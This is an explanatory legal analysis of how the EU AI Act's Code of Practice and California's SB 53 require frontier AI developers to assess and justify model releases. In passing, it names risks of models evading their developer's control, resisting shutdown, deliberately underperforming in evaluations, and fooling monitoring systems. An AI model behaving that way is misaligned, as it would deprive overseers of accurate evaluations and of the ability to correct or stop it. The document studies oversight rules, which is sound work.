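# Duties to Justify AI Model Releases under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

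## What are the two sets of rules, and whom do they bind?

A release decision is a developer's decision to make an AI model available to people outside the company. Before releasing one of its most capable models, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google normally tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might escape its operators' control. The developer adds safeguards where the results look worrying, and then someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Until recently, hardly any law obliged a developer to explain that judgement. Two sets of rules now require some explanation. One is the European Union's AI Act, together with a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The other is SB 53, a Californian statute passed in 2025.

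People outside the company have an interest in its reasons for releasing a model because they carry much of the risk and see little of the evidence. The developer designs the tests and runs them on a model that hardly anyone else can use yet, and it may lose money if it delays the release. Some releases also cannot be undone, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies of parameters it has put online for download.

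Developers had begun to publish safety frameworks and system cards before any law required them to. A safety framework is a document that explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across its models. A system card describes the testing and safeguards for one model. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient to ensure necessary transparency and protection of the public".

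### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. It adds stricter rules for those "with systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced in *Article 55* by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The definition contains no figure for deaths or damage.

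The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps engineers use to measure computing effort. According to the news site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines let providers estimate this figure from hardware use or the model's architecture, within a 30% margin of error. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, and that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

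Article 55 puts four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. None of these duties requires the provider to justify a release, and Article 55 does not specify how much risk is tolerable or how much of its reasoning the provider must write down.

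The Code of Practice fills that gap. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Companies that sign it commit, among other things, to keeping a safety framework, deciding by stated criteria whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and giving the AI Office a Model Report with their reasons before the model goes on the EU market.

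Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) is published. Complying with such a standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties, but following the Code does not. The Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. So a company could follow every measure in the Code and still, at least in principle, fail to satisfy the Commission.

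The benefits of signing are practical. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The law firm Skadden (2025) notes that the Commission also takes adherence into account when it sets fines. Article 56 (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) allows the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity within the Union, but the Commission still describes the Code as voluntary on its website.

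### Who signed

The table follows the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as it stood on 9 September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
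| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Signed nothing | Meta, along with every other provider absent from the list, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

The Code's list of signatories began with 26 companies, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The version the European Commission had online in April 2026 showed 28 full signatories. By September, eight of those were no longer listed and one company, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the eight was a large developer, so their removal matters little here.

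The number of companies that owe the AI Office a justification is probably closer to the drafters' guess of 5 to 15 than to 21. Most of the Safety and Security chapter has no effect for a company without a systemic-risk model, but the Commission lets such companies sign it if they specify which of their models they will subject to it.

xAI's partial signature means that it can use the Code to show compliance with Article 55, but must find other means for the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A year later it did accept a European code on the labelling of AI-generated content, as De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti fatti*, but that is a separate document with no bearing on release decisions.

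A company that does not sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55. The Act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to the European Commission, such a company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. A company that refused to sign may therefore still end up explaining its measures against the Code's text. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

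A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. If the AI Office updates the Code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. The Office also promised to treat early signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### SB 53

The governor of California approved the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies based on how much computing power they use and how much revenue they have, whether or not they agree to it.

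SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU rules but fall outside SB 53.

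Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computing power, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Only a large one must also publish a safety framework and include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report. It may use its system card as that report. The statute's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. Because the test is revenue, not investment or spending, a young company with billions in funding and few customers could train a frontier model without having to publish any account of its catastrophic risks.

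Under the statute, a model is deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A launch restricted to a few paying customers seems to qualify. Giving the model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation or help with development does not count as deployment.

"Catastrophic risk" is much narrower than the EU's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

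- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. A model that eroded fundamental rights across a continent, a few people at a time, could pose a systemic risk under the EU Code but no catastrophic risk under SB 53.

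Both thresholds will become outdated as training runs grow. California at least requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

### Dates and legal force

The European dates come from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

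- **2 August 2025:** the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. Providers of new models must comply, but the Commission cannot yet enforce.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 comes into force.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers begin. They include fines and, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists them, requests for information, access to models and recalls.
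- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The law firm summary in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that providers need not retrain these older models where that is not feasible, though they must disclose and justify any missing information.

Nobody could enforce the European duty in its first year. The Californian duty was also in effect for seven months of that year, and the state's Attorney General could enforce it.

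Of the two duties, only SB 53's is strictly statutory. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish the summaries whether or not it has agreed to anything, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer faces the same penalty if it fails to comply with its own safety framework.

In the EU, Article 55 is the statutory part, and it binds every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. The requirement to justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable comes from the Code. It applies only to companies that choose to rely on the Code, and a signatory that ignored it would in effect lose its chosen way of showing compliance with Article 55. If Meta puts a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it must show the Commission that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, but it does not have to provide a Model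 Report in the form the Code sets out.

A weakness of SB 53 is that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. By late November 2026, the Trump administration had tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, when Keith reported on the dispute in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors,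 Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

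## What must a developer tell the EU to justify releasing a model?

A signatory's duty to justify a release comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which sets out ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Under the measures that bear on a release, a developer sets its criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the model's risks, decides whether to proceed, and prepares a Model Report.

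### Criteria for an acceptable risk

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to state and justify its criteria for accepting a risk in its safety framework. The signatory must also describe in general terms which safeguards each level of risk would require. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. If governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions, the framework must describe the process.

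The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. A company's first framework should therefore reach the Office no later than about a week before the model's release.

Measure 4.1 governs the criteria themselves. Every developer has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
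- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and assess any that it finds.

For each of the four risks, the developer has to define measurable risk tiers. It must base them mainly on the model's capabilities, but may also consider how the model tends to behave or its own estimates of the risk. For the additional risks, it can use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. An earlier version, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives an example of a tier for illustration only: a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost.

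The developer must define at least one tier above the level the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top of its scale has to extend the scale. Under Measure 4.1, reaching a particular tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable, and the developer chooses which safeguards go with each tier.

The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify how using them this way "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. A company could easily state that it will release any model below its third cyber tier, but it is harder to show why those models, with the planned safeguards, do not pose too much risk. The overall risk may also be too high even if each risk is tolerable on its own, and the measure gives no method for adding a risk of manipulation to a risk of biological attack.

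When the developer applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin, an allowance for the ways in which its assessment could turn out too optimistic. The margin has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of the risk may change.** A model can become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone gives it better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** The testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
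- **The safeguards may fail.** Users may get round them or switch them off.

Measure 4.1 requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk. It sets no minimum size and does not require a number.

### The decision to proceed

Before release, the developer carries out a full risk assessment. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and estimates its probability and severity, which it may express as numbers or as labels such as "moderate" or "critical". It then compares the results with its criteria.

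Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as to putting it on the market, so in principle a finding of unacceptable risk could halt a training run or stop a company from using its own model internally. If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, it must fix the problem before going on. That may mean withholding the model, restricting access or recalling a model already on the market. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment.

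The developer makes this determination itself. The chapter has no approval step, and the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to read its report before launching the model.

### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 contains the duty to justify the release. The Model Report must include:

1. a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins;
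2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
3. a description of how the developer decided to proceed, including whether input from outside actors informed the decision, and whether and how input from independent external evaluators did.

The first item depends heavily on the word "detailed", which the chapter does not define. One of its recitals says the level of detail in reporting should be proportionate to the risk, and small and medium-sized companies may write less where their size and capacity require it. The measure does not mention the benefits of a release, so it is unclear whether a developer may accept more risk from a more useful model.

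The second item is probably the most helpful for checking a justification later, because the developer must state in advance what would count against its reasoning. A company that relies on its model refusing dangerous requests could name the discovery of a technique that reliably defeats the refusals. One that relies on its model being too weak to help an attacker could name a specific increase in its test scores. However, the developer chooses these conditions and could word them too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they had occurred.

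The third item covers how the developer made the decision. The developer must report whether and how external evaluators informed it. For governments and other outside actors, it need only report whether they did, although its framework should already describe the process. A company that consulted no government can say so. Notes to the *Third Draft* explicitly state that the rule on outside input in the framework did not require developers to obtain such input or anyone's authorisation, only to be open about whether there had been any. Measure 7.2 does not expressly require the developer to report who made the decision or whether anyone in the company objected, though a full description of how the company decided would presumably cover both.

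### The evidence behind the reasons

Measure 7.3 is much more specific. It requires the developer to include all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For these, the developer must describe the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how the scores compare across model versions, across test settings and, where applicable, with human performance. It must also supply its risk estimates, the results of its modelling of how harm could occur, and its assumptions about how people would use the model.

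Part of this evidence concerns elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out a model's full capability. A low score on a test of biological knowledge is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The Code of Practice therefore requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and to test it with the kinds of tools that users are likely to give it. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The developer must explain in the Model Report how testers carried out elicitation for each relevant evaluation.

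The developer must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the fully elicited model. The AI Office can use this comparison to see how much the case for release depends on the safeguards. If it depends on them heavily, an appendix to the chapter requires correspondingly thorough tests of the safeguards, including against people trying to break them. The Model Report must also list every safety measure and explain its limitations.

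For each relevant evaluation, the developer must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Because the samples are random, the developer cannot pick only flattering ones, but five samples can easily miss rare behavior. If a model did something alarming in 2% of test runs, five random samples would contain no example of it about nine times out of ten. To partly make up for this, the developer must also include any particular record that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further random samples.

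Most developers must also bring in independent external evaluators before the release. A developer can go without them if its search fails, for example after leaving a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.4, it must attach any available reports from the evaluators and explain why it chose those evaluators, or explain why it had none. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, and existing confidentiality agreements can keep a report out of the file.

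The rest of the Model Report gives context. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the principles it should follow, as well as its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). Under Measure 7.3, the developer also gives a general account of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.5, it reports anything that could change the risks more widely, such as a method that makes it easier to spread training across many sites, or written reasoning that has become harder for humans to follow.

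A developer would struggle to satisfy Measure 7.3 with stock phrases, because it requires specific results, samples and test descriptions. Measure 7.2 leaves more room for stock phrases. A company could in theory file hundreds of pages of results and then assert in a few paragraphs that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office would have good grounds for saying that this justification lacks detail, but it could base that argument only on the undefined word "detailed".

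### Filing, updating and keeping records

Measure 7.7 requires the developer to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to redact. It may not withhold information from the Office to protect trade secrets, because the Office must keep the information confidential under the AI Act.

A developer can file the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. In that case, it must send an interim report without delay, containing the reasons under Measure 7.2 and the information on wider changes under Measure 7.5. The test results and samples can come later. The drafters evidently thought the AI Office needed the justification immediately, but for up to about three weeks it may have the developer's conclusions about a model already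 in use without the evidence for them.

Measure 7.6 also requires the developer to update the Model Report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. This could be a condition the developer listed under Measure 7.2, a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, or new tools or further training that made the model more capable. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the developer must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it.

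For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The developer does not have to do so if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one. Each updated report must include a changelog that explains what the developer changed and why.

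Measure 10.1 also requires the developer to keep records that the AI Office can request. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, which the developer must keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The developer must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and mitigation, but it does not have to collect them in one place until the Office asks. It is unclear whether the ten-year rule, which appears before the passage on key decisions, applies to them.

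These records, made at the time, could show something that a Model Report does not, such as that the developer considered a stricter tier and then abandoned it. A developer writes the report after deciding to go ahead, and is likely to present the decision in an orderly way. But the duty is to keep track of decisions, and a bare log of outcomes would arguably satisfy it.

### Models that resemble earlier ones

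A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full process, including submission of a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

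The new model must meet three conditions for each risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the developer must have no good reason, such as a known difference between the two models, to expect materially more risk.

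If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to use external evaluators for the risk in question or give them free access to the model after launch. It also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly update too. It still has to file a Model Report that gives the reasons required under Measure 7.2 and explains how both models meet the criteria.

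The shortcut makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that the developer has already assessed. But a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if its developer never filed a justification for it. The appendix also does not expressly prevent a developer from using each new model as the reference for the next, so small gains that the developer may disregard one at a time could add up. The developer must allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

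### What the public gets

The duties described so far are owed to the AI Office, while Measure 10.2 covers publication. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer decides in the first instance. Under this wording, a developer could argue that the AI Office has the full report and that publishing a summary would not reduce the risk. A critic could reply, also consistently with the wording, that outside researchers may find mistakes in an assessment and that companies building on the model need to know which risks remain.

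If the developer publishes a summary of its Model Report, it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must give high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place. It does not have to include the justification for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, or how the developer reached its decision.

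A developer that published its test results and safeguards but not its reasoning would not breach any explicit requirement. It is fair to argue that the summary of a Model Report should still include the reasoning, since that is the report's most important part, especially as Samwald and colleagues define "including" elsewhere in the chapter as introducing a minimum. Under the Code, the fullest justification goes in the Model Report itself, which the public has no right to see.

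### How the duty changed during drafting

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025. The final text followed in July. Early drafts included key performance indicators, such as the number of engineering hours spent on elicitation. The drafters removed these from the third draft, in many cases because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target while missing its purpose. In the drafting plan near the front of that draft, they wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The Code's reliance on written reasons was therefore deliberate, and it makes the wording of the duty to give reasons more important. That wording changed again between March and July.

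| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | At least one tier at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without adequate safeguards | At least one tier that the model has not reached |
| Justifying the tiers | How the developer chose them and how they relate to a harmful outcome | How using them ensures that the risks are acceptable |
| Link to the decision | The comparison with the criteria "informs" the decision | The developer proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable |
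| Safety margin | "Sufficiently wide", and quantitative where possible | "Appropriate", with no preference for numbers |
| Reasons for release | "A clear chain of reasoning" based on the data in the report | "A detailed justification" |
| When the reasons fail | The conditions under which they would no longer hold | The reasonably foreseeable conditions |
| How the developer decided | Whether and how external assessors informed the decision | A description of the whole decision, including outside input |

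Some of these changes strengthened the duty. The final text ties the release more firmly to the outcome of the assessment, although the draft already required developers to act if a risk was unacceptable. The final text also requires an account of the whole decision and includes a rule about random samples that was missing from the corresponding measure in the draft.

The removal of the "chain of reasoning" seems to be the most significant change in the other direction. The draft required the developer to base each step of its reasoning on data in the same report. A justification can be detailed without showing how the developer got from a test score to its conclusion. The AI Office may still expect developers to connect the two under the final version, since the chapter tells signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. But under the draft it could have rejected a report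 for a missing step, and now it has to argue that the report lacks detail.

The final text also removed the draft's unacceptable tier. Under the draft, each developer would have had to name a level of capability at which it regarded the risk as unacceptable, at least without adequate safeguards, and describe the circumstances in which it would not proceed. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, praised this measure in *EU AI Act*, its March 2025 comment on the draft, for making the process behind release decisions more transparent. Developers must still justify their criteria under the final text, but they no longer have to specify a point at which they would stop.

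The drafters also widened the shortcut for similar models. The draft limited it to models derived directly from one that had already been through the Code's process, for instance by fine-tuning or compression. The drafters warned at the time that defining similar models too broadly could "open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. The final version no longer required models to be directly derived and allowed older models to serve as references.

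The *Third Draft* already called for publication only "where necessary" to enable the assessment and mitigation of risks when it appeared in March. The chairs of the drafting groups mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in their closing statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, but did not connect these to particular changes in the text.

### Do developers set their own standard?

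A developer that signs the Code defines the risk tiers, selects the safeguards for each tier and chooses the size of the safety margin. It also runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. A critic could object that the developer can hardly fail, since it can set the standard at a level its model already meets. The chapter's glossary supports this objection somewhat, because it defines acceptance criteria as those that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, but never defines "acceptable".

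The Code sets a partial outside standard in one area, protecting models from theft. A signatory chooses its own security goal, but the goal must cover at least outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code sets no similar minimum for biological weapons or loss of control. The second draft had required developers to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", but the drafters removed this requirement from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom they had given developers to define tiers in different ways.

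There was a reasonable case for letting developers set their own criteria in 2025, because a number fixed in the Code might well have been a bad one. Describing an attacker's budget is easier than deciding what probability of catastrophe society should tolerate, and nobody can yet measure that probability well for an AI model. A fixed capability limit could also go out of date within months.

Developers must justify the criteria in their framework before they apply them to a model. The framework must also be state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. CSET described the chapter as a minimum standard that went far beyond industry practice at the time. A company that loosened a tier so that it could release a new model would have to record the change in its framework's changelog and explain it to the AI Office. It might be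 able to do so quite late, because the rule that a developer must approve its framework two weeks before a release does not specify whether it also covers updates.

The AI Office can also contest the criteria. It receives every signatory's framework without redactions, so it can compare companies' tiers even though there is no common scale. Since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, the Office could find that a developer met its own criteria but still failed to mitigate systemic risks as Article 55 requires. To do this, it needs staff who can argue technical points with a developer's specialists. When the Code came out, its chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. According to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the Office's staff were exceptional but few, constantly faced urgent deadlines, and included no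 one whose job was to follow developments at the frontier.

These replies answer part of the objection. The AI Office can challenge a developer whose tiers are vague, whose tests are weak or whose justification does not follow from its evidence. It would find it harder to challenge a developer that reasoned carefully from a high tolerance for risk, because the Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Two companies with identical models and test results could reach opposite decisions about release, and each could file a detailed justification consistent with its own framework.

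## What must a developer publish in California when it releases a model?

A developer covered by SB 53 publishes its transparency report, whereas a signatory to the EU Code sends its Model Report to the AI Office in confidence. The Californian report can contain much less, though. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which sets out SB 53's publication duties, requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, but does not require it to say why the release was justified.

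### The transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website no later than the day it deploys the model. Subsection (c)(1) lists seven items that every frontier developer has to include, whatever its revenue:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
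- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A developer could cover all seven in half a page without mentioning a single risk. Subsection (c)(2) therefore matters more. It requires a large frontier developer to add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework;
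- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for this model.

The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. A developer that tested whether its model could help a novice produce a pathogen would have to summarise the test and its outcome. The law does not expressly require it to say how human experts scored on the same test or how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's full capability, both of which belong in a Model Report under the EU Code. For third-party evaluators, one sentence naming the organisation and what it tested might be enough. The developer would have to summarise the evaluators' findings only if their work formed part of the assessments under its framework.

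Subsection (c)(3) lets a system card serve as the transparency report, so companies don't have to write the same thing twice. They also don't have to mark which passages the law requires. A system card may contain far more than SB 53 requires, so a long and careful one does not show that the law required that length or care. Subsection (c)(4) encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

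The duty to publish depends on deployment, so a developer need not publish a report while it uses a model only within the company or shares it with outsiders mainly for evaluation. A large developer must explain in its framework how it determines when it has modified a model enough to need a new report, so it sets the threshold itself, at least initially. A company that improves a model slightly every few weeks might never consider any single update substantial.

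### No duty to explain the decision

To give reasons for a release, a developer would have to report its assessment results and also explain why they were good enough. The explanation is hardest to give when the results are mixed. Suppose a model outperforms most specialists on a virology test, and its safeguards block 98% of dangerous requests. A report of these two facts would arguably satisfy the clause on results, even if the developer never explained why it accepted that the other 2% would get through.

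Subsection (a)(4) comes closest to a duty to give reasons. It requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches reviewing its assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively internally. This description covers the process in general terms for all of the developer's frontier models. For example, a developer might write that a group of executives reviews the test results before every launch, but it would not have to publish why the group approved a particular model.

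SB 53 also does not require the developer to formally conclude whether the risk is acceptable, so its report need not include the kind of determination that a signatory to the EU Code must defend.

The legislature did require a "justification" for redactions and for material modifications of the framework. A large developer must publish a materially modified framework within 30 days, together with its reasons for the change. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". A developer would probably have to explain raising its threshold for dangerous capabilities, but it does not have to explain releasing a model that falls just below an existing threshold. Because it has 30 days to publish, a developer could also loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule and publish its justification almost a month later.

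### How reasons can come in indirectly

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer promises there to publish its reasons for each release, or not to release a model above a certain level of capability without particular safeguards, it is legally required to keep that promise.

A reader can sometimes work out why a developer released a model by combining the rule in the framework with the facts in the transparency report. If the framework says that models below level 3 need no extra safeguards, and the report puts the new model at level 2, the grounds for release are fairly clear. The reader can't do this when the framework leaves the decision to executives' judgement, since almost any decision would be consistent with it. SB 53 permits such a framework. The developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", but the thresholds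 do not have to be measurable, unlike risk tiers under the EU Code.

The duty to comply with its own framework may encourage a company to write a vague one, because precise promises are easier to break. The duty to justify material changes partly offsets this, since a company would have to explain publicly why it was replacing a precise framework with a vague one.

Subsection (e) also forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it has implemented and complied with its framework. The subsection exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief without a reasonable basis is not enough.

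A developer that states that its model poses no serious catastrophic risk therefore needs reasonable grounds for the statement, though it does not have to publish them. The grounds would probably become public only if the Attorney General challenged the statement. A company can reduce its legal risk by reporting test results without drawing an overall conclusion, but this leaves out the reasoning that some readers want. It would still have to choose the results carefully, because a selective summary could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

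Outsiders will rarely know enough to spot a false statement, but employees may. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. An employee who knew that executives had ignored a review required by the framework could use either route. The public might not find out, because the California Public Records Act does not apply to the employees' reports.

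### What the developer can keep back

Subsection (f) lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 gives state offices no routine procedure for requesting the unredacted version, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. The EU Code is stricter here because a signatory may not cite trade secrets to withhold information from the AI Office.

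Redaction may also often be unnecessary. A developer that must publish only a summary can often leave out an awkward detail instead of redacting it, and then it has no redaction to describe.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries that the public cannot see. These cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies to the Office in writing. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the Public Records Act.

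These summaries could matter for a release because a company may use a model for months before selling it. But SB 53 does not specify what information about internal deployments the summaries should contain, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper proposes several disclosures, including how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested a model's ability to fool the systems that monitor it. A developer could leave all of this out and still argue that it had sent a summary. The law also does not require the summary to discuss whether the model should be released later.

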